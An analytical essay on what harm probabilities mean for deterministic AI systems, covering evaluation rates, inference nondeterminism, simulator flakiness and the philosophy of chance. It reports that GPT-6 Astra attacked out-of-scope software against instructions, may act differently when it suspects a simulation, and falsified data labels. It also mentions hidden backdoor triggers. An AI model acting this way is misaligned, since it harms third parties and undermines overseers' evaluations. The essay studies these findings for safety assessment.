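# Objective harm probabilities for deterministic neural networks and simulators

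## What a harm probability means when the system is deterministic

A harm probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely an AI system is to cause a specified kind of damage. It can serve as evidence in a safety case, which AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The practice comes from older engineering, where people quote failure rates for valves and bridges. But valves wear, and each storm loads a bridge differently. A neural network is a list of numbers, its weights, plus instructions for combining them with an input, and the same arithmetic on the same numbers always gives the same answer. A system is *deterministic* when its complete starting state and its rules allow only one outcome. In principle, this is true of both the network and the simulator used to test it, which is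 also a program. A probability strictly between 0 and 1 therefore needs explaining. A safety case ought to make clear whether the probability reflects something that varies between runs or someone's incomplete knowledge.

### One model, several rates

In September 2026 AISI published a rate of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model it had tested before release. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the model sometimes attacked outside software it had not been asked to touch. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The runs involved no live systems, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this activity.

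The weights do not change from run to run, so the percentage must come from something else, partly from how language models produce text. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a sampler uses a random number to pick one. That number normally comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that computes all its output from a single starting number, the *seed*. Two runs with different seeds can differ from the first token onward and produce quite different text.

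How often the behaviour occurs also depends heavily on the instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes earlier results from AISI. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs. After AISI edited the instructions to rule the internet out more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports complete attacks in 26 of 50 runs under one set of instructions, and in 4 of 49 when the instructions put everything not specifically listed out of scope.

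| What AISI ran on GPT-6 Astra | Runs with the behaviour | Rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result, September 2026 | – | 29.2% | Help Net Security |
| Comparison of instructions, less explicit scope | 26 of 50 | 52% | Financial Express |
| Comparison of instructions, more explicit scope | 4 of 49 | 8% | Financial Express |
| Earlier test, internet not mentioned | 60 of 499 | 12% | OpenAI |
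| Earlier test, internet more explicitly ruled out | 2 of 500 | 0.4% | OpenAI |

The rates span two orders of magnitude for what is nominally one model. The drops within each pair are easy to explain because the instructions changed. The gap between 12% and 29.2% is harder to explain. It could come from a different mix of exercises, a different pre-release version of the weights, or a different rule for what counts as an attack. These are separate parts of the calculation, so it helps to have notation that distinguishes them.

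### The outcome function and the harm set

Write a whole run of the system as

y = F(θ, x, s, w).

Here θ (theta) is the model's weights, x is its input (the instructions and any documents it receives), s is the seed, and w is the starting state of the simulated world. The *outcome function* F represents the entire run, from the first instruction to the last action, and y is the single outcome in which that run ends.

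Now let B be the collection of outcomes that count as harm. For given weights, the *harm set* is

H = { (x, s, w) : F(θ, x, s, w) is in B },

which in words is every combination of input, seed and starting state from which the run ends in harm. There is no probability in H. A given combination belongs to it or does not. Probability comes in only with the *input measure*, written μ (mu), which is a probability distribution over the combinations: it gives each group of them a share of the total, and the shares add up to 1. The harm probability is the share that falls on the harm set,

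p = μ(H).

When there are finitely many combinations, one computes p by adding up the shares of those in H.

A different model changes θ and a stricter definition of harm changes B, and either change alters the harm set. Rewording the instructions leaves the harm set unchanged but moves the measure to another part of the input space. When AISI compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same mix of exercises, the measure is the same for both, so the difference comes from the weights, whatever the mix was. In its one-line summary of the evaluation, AISI claims only that Astra carries out such activity more often than previous OpenAI models. That comparison is better supported than the 29.2% figure alone, which nobody can interpret without knowing the mix.

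The starting state w cannot always be specified in full. In the earlier tests, as OpenAI describes them, other language models simulated all the tool calls, so a complete w would have to include those models' weights and seeds. That is a lot of information, but it fits in a computer. For a model in ordinary use, w would have to include the users and whatever part of the internet the model can reach, which no one can write down. The formula still makes sense there as an idealisation, but no one knows μ.

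AISI's main reservation about its results is that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. Every w that AISI tried was simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly infers that its targets are fake, the harm set covers many simulated states and few real ones, so a harm rate of 29.2% in simulated states is little evidence about the rate in real ones. OpenAI concedes that the evaluations would then be notably weaker evidence about real-world behaviour. In reply, the same document cites previous incidents in which models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then went out of scope.

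### A delivery robot with 65,536 seeds

In an invented example, a neural network steers a delivery robot through a simulated street. The weights, the delivery instruction and the starting positions of everything in the street are fixed, and only the seed varies. The seed can be any whole number from 0 to 65,535, so there are 65,536 possible seeds. It determines when pedestrians step off the kerb and how the robot's sampler chooses between nearly equal options. An engineer runs the simulation once with each seed, and 131 of the runs end in a collision.

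With everything else held constant, the harm set is simply a list of 131 seeds. If every seed has an equal share, then

p = 131 / 65,536 ≈ 0.0020,

or 0.2%, about one run in 500. If instead the operator has already typed in seed 40,961, the whole of the measure sits on that one number, and the harm probability is 1 if 40,961 is on the list and 0 if it isn't. Philosophers call a probability of exactly 0 or 1 *trivial*. By giving the colliding seeds a larger or smaller share, one can get any value in between, without touching a line of the robot's code.

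This assumes that the hardware executes the program as specified, which real machines do not always do. A program is *nominally deterministic* when its formal semantics allow only one outcome, even if the hardware behaves differently.

Two people can say "0.2%" about this robot and mean different things. An operator who draws a fresh seed for each delivery means that, over many deliveries, about one in 500 will end in a collision. Her uncertainty is *aleatory*, meaning that it comes from variation between trials. Her colleague knows that the seed is 40,961 but has not looked at the list. The run has only one possible ending and he doesn't know which, so his uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from not knowing something fixed. His 0.2% is a *credence*, or degree of belief, and it will change to 0 or 1 once he looks at the list. Looking at the list would not change the operator's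 figure as long as she keeps drawing fresh seeds.

A *chance* here is a probability fixed by the world, independent of anyone's beliefs or evidence. If another algorithm supplies the operator's fresh seeds, each draw was already determined, so her 0.2% may be no more a chance than her colleague's probability is. Some philosophers conclude that a deterministic world contains no chances except 0 and 1. The labels "aleatory" and "epistemic" don't settle the matter, because they depend on which things a person has chosen to treat as varying and which as fixed.

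In practice, one number usually reflects both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the engineer can do only 500 runs instead of 65,536. If she draws seeds at random, she should expect about one collision, but she has a 37% probability of seeing none, and a report of "no collisions in 500 runs" would then be accurate but misleading. She doesn't know how many of the 65,536 seeds cause a collision, though she can find out with more runs. AISI's figures are uncertain in the same way. If the 499 earlier runs behave like independent draws, 60 attacks give a 95% confidence interval of about 9.5% to 15% for the underlying rate. The smaller sample of 26 in 50 gives an interval of about 39% to 65%. AISI has released a tool for this problem, optstop, which keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimates are precise or stable. But AISI could not learn from any number of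 further runs whether it had picked the right mix of exercises.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, which is close to the robot's 0.2%. OpenAI reports no false labels in 20,000 further runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. Sampling error is small in both figures. They differ because they were measured on different inputs.

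### Guaranteed safe AI

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes an ambitious use of harm probabilities in AI safety. It defines a family of approaches that aim to give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee instead of a record of passed tests. Each approach needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, and a *safety specification*, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

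The strongest guarantee is a formal proof that the system will meet the specification on all inputs. A weaker one is a sound upper bound on the probability that the system violates the specification. If neither is achievable, Dalrymple and colleagues allow an estimate of such a bound that converges as the computation continues. They also call for a specification that encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation, and a world model that covers all future effects relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible.

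The robot is a small example of a guaranteed-safe system. Its specification is "no collision", its world model is the simulator's rules plus the assumption that all seeds are equally likely, and its verifier is the engineer's brute-force run through every seed. The engineer can't prove safety for all inputs, because 131 seeds are counterexamples, but the run does give an exact upper bound of 0.2% on the probability of violation. The simulator's rules determine which seeds cause harm and add no randomness, so this probability comes from the assumption that all seeds are equally likely, which the verifier does not check. If the seeds in use are distributed differently, even a flawless verifier can certify a bound of 0.2% that is far from the robot's actual probability of collision.

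Because a single world model is a lot to trust, Dalrymple and colleagues allow for a set of them, or a probability distribution over them. The two options give different harm probabilities. Suppose the robot has a collision probability of 0.2% on a dry street and 3% on a wet one. An engineer who refuses to put probabilities on the weather (treating it as what economists call Knightian uncertainty) has to take the worst case and certify 3%. An engineer who gives the wet street a probability of 10% can average the two and get 0.48%. If the street is already wet or already dry, though, no series of runs on it would show a collision rate of 0.48%, so the average at least partly reflects the engineer's ignorance of the street's condition.

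The case against relying on tests is strong, and it can be stated in terms of harm sets. An evaluator draws starting conditions from a different measure than the one that applies in actual use. Testers spent several months on ChatGPT before its release, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. A developer, or someone who has tampered with the training, can also give a model a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find without already knowing it. In both examples, people seek out the harm set. Its probability may be tiny under the tester's measure but close to 1 under an adversary's, because the adversary picks the conditions.

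Even in favorable cases, estimating a failure rate requires assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles in the same operating domain. The "probably" is needed because a vehicle with a constant rate of exactly one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one. They also point out that human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such vehicles once they are used to them. The failure rate would then rise even though the vehicle's software and the harm set had stayed the same.

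If two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, and their failures are independent, they fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². A deterministic component fails on a fixed set of conditions, so independence is a claim about how much the two components' sets overlap under the measure. Suppose the robot's camera and laser scanner each miss an obstacle in 1% of situations. If both fail only in fog, and always in fog, they fail together in 1% of situations, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent.

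Bridge building is an encouraging example of what theory can do for safety. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison with neural networks is loose, though, because each bridge has its own steel and its own river, so a defect in one may be little evidence of a defect in another. A million copies of one network share a single harm set. If a widely shared prompt is in that set, every copy that receives the prompt under matching conditions does the same harmful thing.

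AISI's September 2026 figures are still counts from test runs, with no verifier and no bound that covers untested conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped to get beyond this kind of evidence.

### Three senses of "objective"

People who ask whether a harm probability is objective may mean any of three things, and a probability can be objective in one of these senses but not the others.

People who ask for an objective probability may want a number that describes something outside anybody's mind. The robot's figure of 131 collisions in 65,536 seeds does, because it is a fact about a program and was true before the engineer ran the first seed. It is less clear whether this proportion is a probability, since it becomes a probability of collision only when combined with a claim about how seeds arise. That claim may also describe the world if some physical process produces all seeds equally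 often. But if the seeds are weighted equally only for convenience, the proportion is objective and the probability is not.

They may want a number that some people can be more right about than others. This is a weaker demand, and a credence can meet it. Suppose two engineers know the count and know that the seed has already been chosen, but not how it was chosen or which seed it is. One puts the probability of a collision at 0.2%, and the other puts it at 60% because of a bad feeling. Neither figure is a proportion of possible endings for this run, which has only one. The second engineer has still made a mistake, even if the robot does collide, because nothing in his evidence supports 60%. People disagree about how far evidence determines what probability someone should assign, and the first engineer assumes that seeds should get equal probability when nothing is known to distinguish them.

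Or they may want a number that barely changes when the detailed assumptions behind it change. Whether they can have one depends on how the harm set is laid out, which a count doesn't show. Suppose the 131 colliding seeds are spread evenly, about one in every 500. An operator who only types seeds below 1,000 will meet about two of them, and her collision rate is still 0.2%. If all 131 lie below 1,000 instead, the overall count is the same but her rate is 13.1%. Two safety engineers who disagree about operators' habits can still agree on the risk if the colliding seeds are evenly spread, but if the seeds are clustered, the risk depends on those habits.

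AISI's rates do well by the first standard, at least as records of whether attacks took place in the institute's runs. They look much worse on stability, though not every entry in the table should count against them. An instruction that expressly rules out the internet creates a new task, and a model that responded to it in the same way as before would be more worrying without making the rates any more objective. The problem is the unexplained gap between 12% and 29.2% in two evaluations with the same author, subject and broad description. Until someone identifies which difference between the evaluations produced that gap, neither figure can safely be applied to a third set of exercises, let alone outside the simulator.

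## How far networks, samplers and simulators are deterministic in practice

The list of 131 colliding seeds for the delivery robot is only useful if a seed that causes a collision once causes one every time. In theory it does, because the network and the simulator are both nominally deterministic. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, trace this property to a program's formal semantics, which define what each instruction does to memory. For the instruction "add 1 to x", the rule is that if x held the value A, it now holds A + 1, and every other variable keeps its value. The rule must cover the other variables because, if the instruction might also change them, the next state would not be fixed. If every instruction has such a rule, the starting memory and the sequence of inputs determine the whole computation.

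A processor is a physical object, and it can depart from that path because of faults, including intermittent ones that come and go with temperature or humidity. According to Ladkin and colleagues, even a system with perfect hardware gives repeatable results only if it keeps no data from earlier use, has no race conditions (bugs where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first), and isn't connected to anything that changes by itself, even a clock. A language model on a shared server doesn't come close to meeting these conditions.

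### Why the same prompt can give different text

A user can remove the randomness from sampling by setting a parameter called temperature to 0, so that the sampler always picks the token with the highest score. The same prompt should then always give the same text, but on real services it often doesn't.

The explanation starts with arithmetic. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can affect its result. In standard double precision,

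(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6.

The discrepancy is worse when the numbers differ greatly in size. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ before adding the 0.1, it gets 0.1. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders and gets 102 different answers, although the exact sum is 0.

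Rounding makes a program unrepeatable only if something changes the order of its additions, since the same sum in the same order always has the same error. Horace He argues that a language model's forward pass, which computes the scores for the next token from the text so far, doesn't use the kind of addition where the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) add in their results in whatever order they finish. He therefore rejects the common theory that this kind of addition makes language models unrepeatable. When he repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, all the results agreed to the last bit.

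He traces the variation to batching instead. A server handles several users' requests together, and the small GPU programs that do the arithmetic (*kernels*) split up long sums differently for different batch sizes. With a full batch, one core may add up a whole sum. When the server is quiet, several cores may each add up part of the sum and then combine the subtotals. The scores therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is. According to Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, they do not depend on what the other users wrote, since batching changes only how the server adds up a request's own numbers.

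A small shift in the scores usually doesn't change the text. If the two best candidates for the next token score 18.3 and 15.1, a shift of 0.01 leaves the first one ahead. But if they score 18.305 and 18.300, the same shift can reverse their order. The new token is then part of the text the model processes at every later step, so the two runs have different inputs from that point on.

Gond and colleagues sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, one at a time, then sent them again at six requests per second and compared the first 512 tokens of each answer. In the 80 requests they plot, hundreds of tokens typically matched before the first mismatch, and some answers matched throughout. After the first mismatch, though, most requests had few or no matching tokens before the next one. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes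 the same divergence in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Changing the batch size or the number or version of the GPUs can affect these models' accuracy as well as their wording.

### Measuring the variation and removing it

He gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. He got 80 distinct completions of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave "New York City".

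He then switched to *batch-invariant* kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 completions were identical. This is strong evidence for his explanation, because removing one suspected cause eliminated all the variation.

The fix slows models down. On a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, a batch of 1,000 short completions took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A better attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds, 62% longer than with the ordinary software. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, later reduced the overhead to about 34%, and calls exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem". Gond and colleagues found a larger slowdown on a server with 11 simultaneous requests. When just one request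 needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell from 931 to about 415 tokens per second.

The LLM-42 system generates text the fast way, then recomputes recent tokens in batches of fixed shape. If the results differ, it returns to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of requests need no such correction. *CoRun* (2026) describes a scheduling method that pads batches to a fixed shape so that most ordinary kernels give repeatable results. DeepSeek's latest model family uses batch-invariant kernels in both training and inference. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the performance overhead as minimal, though this is the developers' own assessment.

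Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define deterministic inference more strictly in *Vosti*. For a fixed model and configuration, two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state must get bit-for-bit identical scores at every position that both reach. They varied three things that can change on a server: the batch, the size of the pieces in which the server reads a prompt, and whether it reuses stored work from an earlier request. They also compared scores computed while generating an answer with scores computed while reading the same answer as a prompt. The table totals their results across all four kinds of test, with 784 comparisons per model. FA3 and Triton are alternative sets of attention kernels, and vLLM is another open-source serving program.

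| Serving program and mode | Identical scores, Llama3.1-8B | Identical scores, Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, default | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 402 | 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

A "deterministic" setting can thus work perfectly on one model and fail on another. A failure doesn't always change the text, because scores can differ in their last bits without changing any token. But an engineer who relies on the setting to replay a harmful run might not be able to reproduce it. Vosti, the serving program that Qin and colleagues built, also has a machine-checked proof, which assumes that the compiler translates the kernels correctly. Vosti generates text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly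 than either program's default mode.

The sampler is much easier to reproduce. Its choice is a fixed function of the scores and its own recorded state, including the state of the pseudo-random generator, so the same scores and state always give the same choice. Reproducibility is less developed for image generators. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) finds that the existing fixes all target text models and reports no known equivalent that has been evaluated for text-to-image models.

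### Driving simulators

Simulators for self-driving cars often run on game engines, whose makers prioritize smooth graphics over exact repetition. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) tested CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal Engine. They set up six scenes at a T-junction, fixed the route of every car and pedestrian, and ran each scene 1,000 times. At each moment, they measured how widely each one's position varied around its average path across the runs. They had set 1 cm as the acceptable spread beforehand, because a larger one could make it hard to tell a collision from a near miss.

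With two pedestrians and no cars, the largest spread was less than a billionth of a millimetre. It reached 3 cm when two cars passed without touching, 31 cm when two cars collided, and 59 cm when a car hit a pedestrian. In that last scene, a second car not involved in the collision also began to vary about five seconds later. Chance and colleagues got the spread below 1 cm in every scene only by ignoring everything after a collision and keeping the computer's load at or below 75%.

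Deviations can also be rare enough to miss. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than about 10 cm. If those three fell at random among the 1,000, an engineer who stopped after 100 runs would have had a 73% chance of seeing none of them, and might have concluded that the simulator was deterministic.

In a driving simulator, a difference of a few centimetres can change whether a run is judged safe. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with the same driving network. In 31.3% of the scenarios, the number of safety violations of at least one kind varied between runs. In one scenario, the car approaches a four-way stop as a red car comes the other way. In some runs it gets through safely, and in others it hits the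 red car. It can also end up in a deadlock, or try to force its way out of one and hit a motorcyclist too.

Newer software has not solved the problem. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 short scenarios in a later version of CARLA and found inconsistent results in 43.6% of them. The requirement to avoid collisions with other vehicles was among the worst affected. The two percentages don't show that CARLA got worse, because the scenarios and the driving network also changed. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave inconsistent results, so a simulator can be much more repeatable than CARLA.

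### An unrecorded input

It is tempting to conclude that these systems are random after all, and that a harm probability could simply describe their randomness. For most of the variation, this is a mistake. He points out that an inference server is deterministic if one counts everything it receives: given exactly the same set of requests, it produces exactly the same outputs. A single user sees variation because she doesn't control or even see the other requests. In the notation for the outcome function, something is missing from the list of arguments. Write

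y = F(θ, x, s, w, u),

where u stands for the batch sizes, stored work, thread timings and anything else outside the program's official inputs that affects its result. The harm set now contains combinations of five things, and the input measure has to cover u as well.

Suppose the delivery robot's network runs on a shared server. With seed 40,961, the robot hits a pedestrian whenever the server is handling more than 32 requests at a critical moment, which happens 3% of the time. An engineer who repeats this seed all week finds a collision rate of about 3%, which looks like a chance inherent in the network. Her colleague, who logged the batch sizes, finds that the robot always collides when the server is busy at that moment and never otherwise. If half the other customers leave, the collision rate will fall, even if the network, seed and street stay the same.

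The other users' behaviour could itself involve chance, which batching would then pass on to the robot. But the resulting probability would still depend on how many users there are and when they send requests, so it can't be determined from the network alone. It also matters who controls u, because an attacker who can send requests to the same server may be able to influence the batch size. A 3% measured under ordinary traffic then offers little assurance.

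The evidence that u is a hidden input is good for language models, because controlling it made all of He's completions identical, but it is weaker for CARLA. Chance and colleagues increased the variation by running other programs on the same computer, and at 75% load they reduced it by giving the simulator higher priority. Both results fit their hypothesis that the timing of threads is largely responsible, but higher priority did not remove all the extra variation. They note that the developers of rr, a debugging tool, made failures replayable by running a program's processes on a single core, and they leave a similarly controlled driving simulator to future work. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes the sources of such variation as generally unknown and hard to control. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting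 Variables* (2025) reports that CARLA doesn't record how many pedestrians and vehicles it successfully placed in a scene. Two runs with the same settings may therefore differ in ways that aren't recorded in their logs.

### Physical noise in the hardware

Radiation is a more plausible source of real chance. A particle from a cosmic ray or a radioactive atom can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and on the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, nothing fixes in advance when a radioactive atom decays. The same five arguments could therefore lead to different outcomes. Servers normally use error-correcting memory, which detects and repairs single flipped bits. Chance and colleagues expect few such errors even without it, unless background radiation is high or the simulation runs for thousands of hours, though they say the rate is difficult to estimate.

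Hardware noise is far too rare to explain 80 different accounts of Feynman's life. If it had altered 0.3% of completions, Horace He would have had only about a 5% chance of getting 1,000 identical ones. But his result can't rule out a rate of one in a million. A safety case that claims a harm probability that low can't dismiss bit flips just because a thousand runs agreed, especially since an uncorrected flip in the stored weights would change θ for every later run until someone reloaded the weights.

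Many processors contain a hardware entropy source, a circuit that turns electrical noise into random bits that an operator can use as a seed. If the circuit produces all 65,536 of the robot's seeds equally often, her 0.2% describes how often a physical process leads to a collision. Whether it is also an objective chance depends on the source of the noise, which may be quantum events or the motion of very many electrons under deterministic laws. The noise affects only the choice of seed. Once the circuit has produced 40,961, the robot's run is no more random than if someone had typed that number in.

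## Whether determinism rules out chances between zero and one

If quantum noise supplies the delivery robot's seed, few philosophers would object to calling the 0.2% a chance until the seed is drawn. Philosophers disagree about the other cases, where an algorithm picks the seed or someone has already typed it in, and existing facts determine the outcome.

For a long time, many thought it obvious that determinism rules out chances between zero and one. Karl Popper wrote that "objective physical probabilities are incompatible with determinism". David Lewis, whose account of chance is the starting point for most later work, asked how a coin's chance of heads could be 50% if it is also zero or one, and answered that "it can't be done". Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, quotes both and points out that such claims need an argument.

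Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2007 that determinism rules out chances strictly between 0 and 1. By Glynn's account, Schaffer accepts that physicists use probabilities in deterministic theories and that these obey the mathematical rules. But many functions obey those rules, and a number counts as a chance only if it is also connected in the right way to other things, including what people should believe, what is possible and what the laws of nature are. Schaffer argues that in a deterministic world, any number strictly between 0 and 1 lacks all three of these connections.

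### Schaffer's argument

Let H be the complete history of a world up to now, L its laws, and A some future event. If the world is deterministic, H and L together entail either that A happens or that it doesn't. Suppose the chance of A, written Ch(A), is strictly between 0 and 1.

The connection to belief comes from Lewis's Principal Principle. Someone who knows the chance of an event should have a credence equal to it, as long as her other evidence is *admissible*, meaning that it bears on the event only by bearing on its chance. Lewis counted past history and the laws as admissible, which allowed him to rewrite the principle as

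Ch(A) = C(A | H and L),

where C is any reasonable initial credence function and the bar means "given". If A is going to happen, H and L entail it, so the right-hand side is 1. If A isn't going to happen, the right-hand side is 0. Either way, Ch(A) can't be strictly between them.

The connection to possibility is that if A has a positive chance, A happens in some possible world with the same laws L and the same history H up to now. Suppose A will not happen in the actual world. Since A has a positive chance, it must happen in some world with the same H and L. But under determinism H and L rule A out, so there is no such world. If A will happen, the same reasoning applies to its not happening, which also has a positive chance, 1 − Ch(A).

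H and L must entail whatever chance A has. In a deterministic world, they entail either A or its opposite, so A's chance is 1 or 0. This step assumes that there is never any chance that events will violate a deterministic law, an assumption Handfield and Wilson (2013) spell out in *Chance and Context*.

The first of these derivations can be applied to the robot by treating its simulated street as a small world whose laws are the simulator's code and the network's weights. When the robot sets off, the world's history consists of the delivery instruction, the starting positions and the seed, 40,961. Assume that the hardware executes the program correctly and that no outside input, such as another user's request, affects the result. Call all these facts K, and suppose an engineer says the chance of a collision on this run is 0.2%.

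1. K entails that the run ends in a collision or entails that it doesn't, because the outcome function has only one value for these arguments.
2. A reasonable credence function gives probability 1 to anything its evidence entails and 0 to anything its evidence rules out, so C(collision | K) is 1 or 0.
3. By the rewritten Principal Principle, the chance of a collision equals C(collision | K).
4. The chance is therefore 1 or 0, and the engineer is wrong.

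The argument works even if nobody has ever run seed 40,961, because step 2 is about an ideal reasoner who immediately sees every logical consequence of her evidence. A real engineer could have all the files and still not know how the run ends. Schaffer's argument also doesn't dispute the engineer's count of seeds that lead to a collision, but on his view the proportion of such seeds isn't the chance of a collision on any particular run.

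### Chances at different levels

Glynn replies that some sciences have probabilistic laws whether or not the particles underneath obey deterministic ones. In his example, Jim and Jill are pea plants that each carry one dominant and one recessive gene for shape and for colour. Round peas are dominant over wrinkled ones, and yellow over green. By Mendel's laws of inheritance, their offspring Tom has a 3/4 chance of round peas and an independent 1/4 chance of green ones, so the chance that his peas are both round and green is

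3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16 = 0.1875.

Suppose these plants live in a world where every particle obeys Newton's laws. The exact state of the particles at the moment of crossing entails either that Tom's peas will be round and green or that they won't. That gives a chance of either 1 or 0 for the same event at the same time.

Glynn accepts both the genetic chance of 0.1875 and the particle-level chance of 1 or 0. Everyone already agrees that chances depend on time, since the chance of rain on Friday can be 30% on Monday and 80% on Thursday. He argues that they also depend on a level of description, so these two chances, which belong to different levels, don't conflict. This dependence on level changes what "the laws" means in each principle of Schaffer's argument.

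| Connection | Schaffer's version | Glynn's version |
|---|---|---|
| To credence | Chance equals reasonable credence given the history and all the laws | Chance at a level equals reasonable credence given the history and that level's laws |
| To possibility | An event with positive chance happens in some world with the same history and all the same laws | An event with positive chance at a level happens in some world with the same history and the same laws of that level |
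| To laws | The history and the laws entail the chance | The history and a level's laws entail the chance at that level |

With Glynn's versions, the derivations still work at the level of particles but fail at the level of genetics, because Mendel's laws allow both outcomes. He doesn't claim that there can be chances between 0 and 1 at a level whose laws are deterministic. Schaffer had set this kind of proposal aside. He assumed that chance depends only on the event, the world and the time, and called it a separate question whether determinism is compatible with a "chance" that depends on anything more. So both could be right about the notion of chance each has in mind.

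Glynn also objects, as Carl Hoefer did in 2007, to the way Lewis rewrote the Principal Principle. A complete history plus deterministic laws entails the outcome, instead of bearing on it only through its chance. This information is inadmissible by Lewis's own definition, so the rewritten principle doesn't follow from the original.

This helps against the formal argument, but Glynn concedes that someone who knew all the laws and the whole history should plausibly go by the chance of 1 or 0. An opponent can then say that people should go by 0.1875 only when they lack some of that knowledge. Schaffer regards such probabilities as epistemic, even when they have a scientific basis.

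In response, Glynn imagines a world that is not quite deterministic, where Tom will have round, green peas unless an extremely improbable quantum event occurs. On Schaffer's possibility principle, the genetic chance that Tom won't have them can be 0.8125, because that outcome is possible. Glynn finds it hardly plausible that removing the last trace of quantum uncertainty would force this chance down to 0, since nothing that matters to peas would have changed. The example is a good objection to the possibility principle taken on its own, but Schaffer could reply that the chance was never 0.8125, because reasonable credence given all the laws was already close to 0.

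Glynn's case also depends on whether Mendel's laws are really laws. On Lewis's account, the laws are the regularities in whichever description of the world's history best balances simplicity, informativeness and fit with what happens. Schaffer argues that the deterministic laws plus the exact initial state of the universe already entail every detail of history, so probabilistic laws add no information. Glynn answers that those laws and that initial state don't imply what to expect in a *kind* of situation. Countless arrangements of particles count as a cross between two such pea plants, and getting a ratio of outcomes for crosses in general requires a further rule that assigns probabilities to those arrangements.

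Glynn's account restricts the laws to one level but leaves the history complete. This causes a problem for the robot that doesn't arise for peas, because the complete history of a computer includes its code, weights and seed, and usually a manual that explains how to run them. Anyone given all that could work out the ending without being told the lower-level laws separately. The history therefore has to be restricted too, as Glynn suggests in an appendix.

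### Histories that branch

List and Pivato (2015) build this restriction into a mathematical model in *Emergent Chance*. A system has a set of possible *states*, and a *history* is a path through them, with one state for each moment. The laws permit only some histories. A history is deterministic if, at every moment, the laws permit only one continuation of the history up to then. If they permit more than one at some moment, the history branches there.

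*Coarse-graining* means sorting a system's detailed states into groups and recording only which group the system is in. The system's coarse history is the sequence of groups it passes through. Because different detailed states can belong to the same group, two systems can share a coarse past and have different futures.

A toy robot with four states is enough to show this. In state 1 it is moving with a clear path, in state 2 it is moving and about to hit a kerb, in state 3 it has stopped with its warning light on, and in state 4 it has stopped with the light off. State 1 always leads to itself, state 2 to state 3, state 3 to state 4, and state 4 back to state 3, so once the robot stops, its light blinks forever. The coarse description records only whether the robot is moving or stopped.

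| Detailed history | Coarse history |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | moving, moving, moving, moving, … |
| 2, 3, 4, 3, … | moving, stopped, stopped, stopped, … |
| 3, 4, 3, 4, … | stopped, stopped, stopped, stopped, … |
| 4, 3, 4, 3, … | stopped, stopped, stopped, stopped, … |

Each detailed state has exactly one successor, so the left-hand column has no branching. In the right-hand column, a robot that starts out moving may keep moving or stop.

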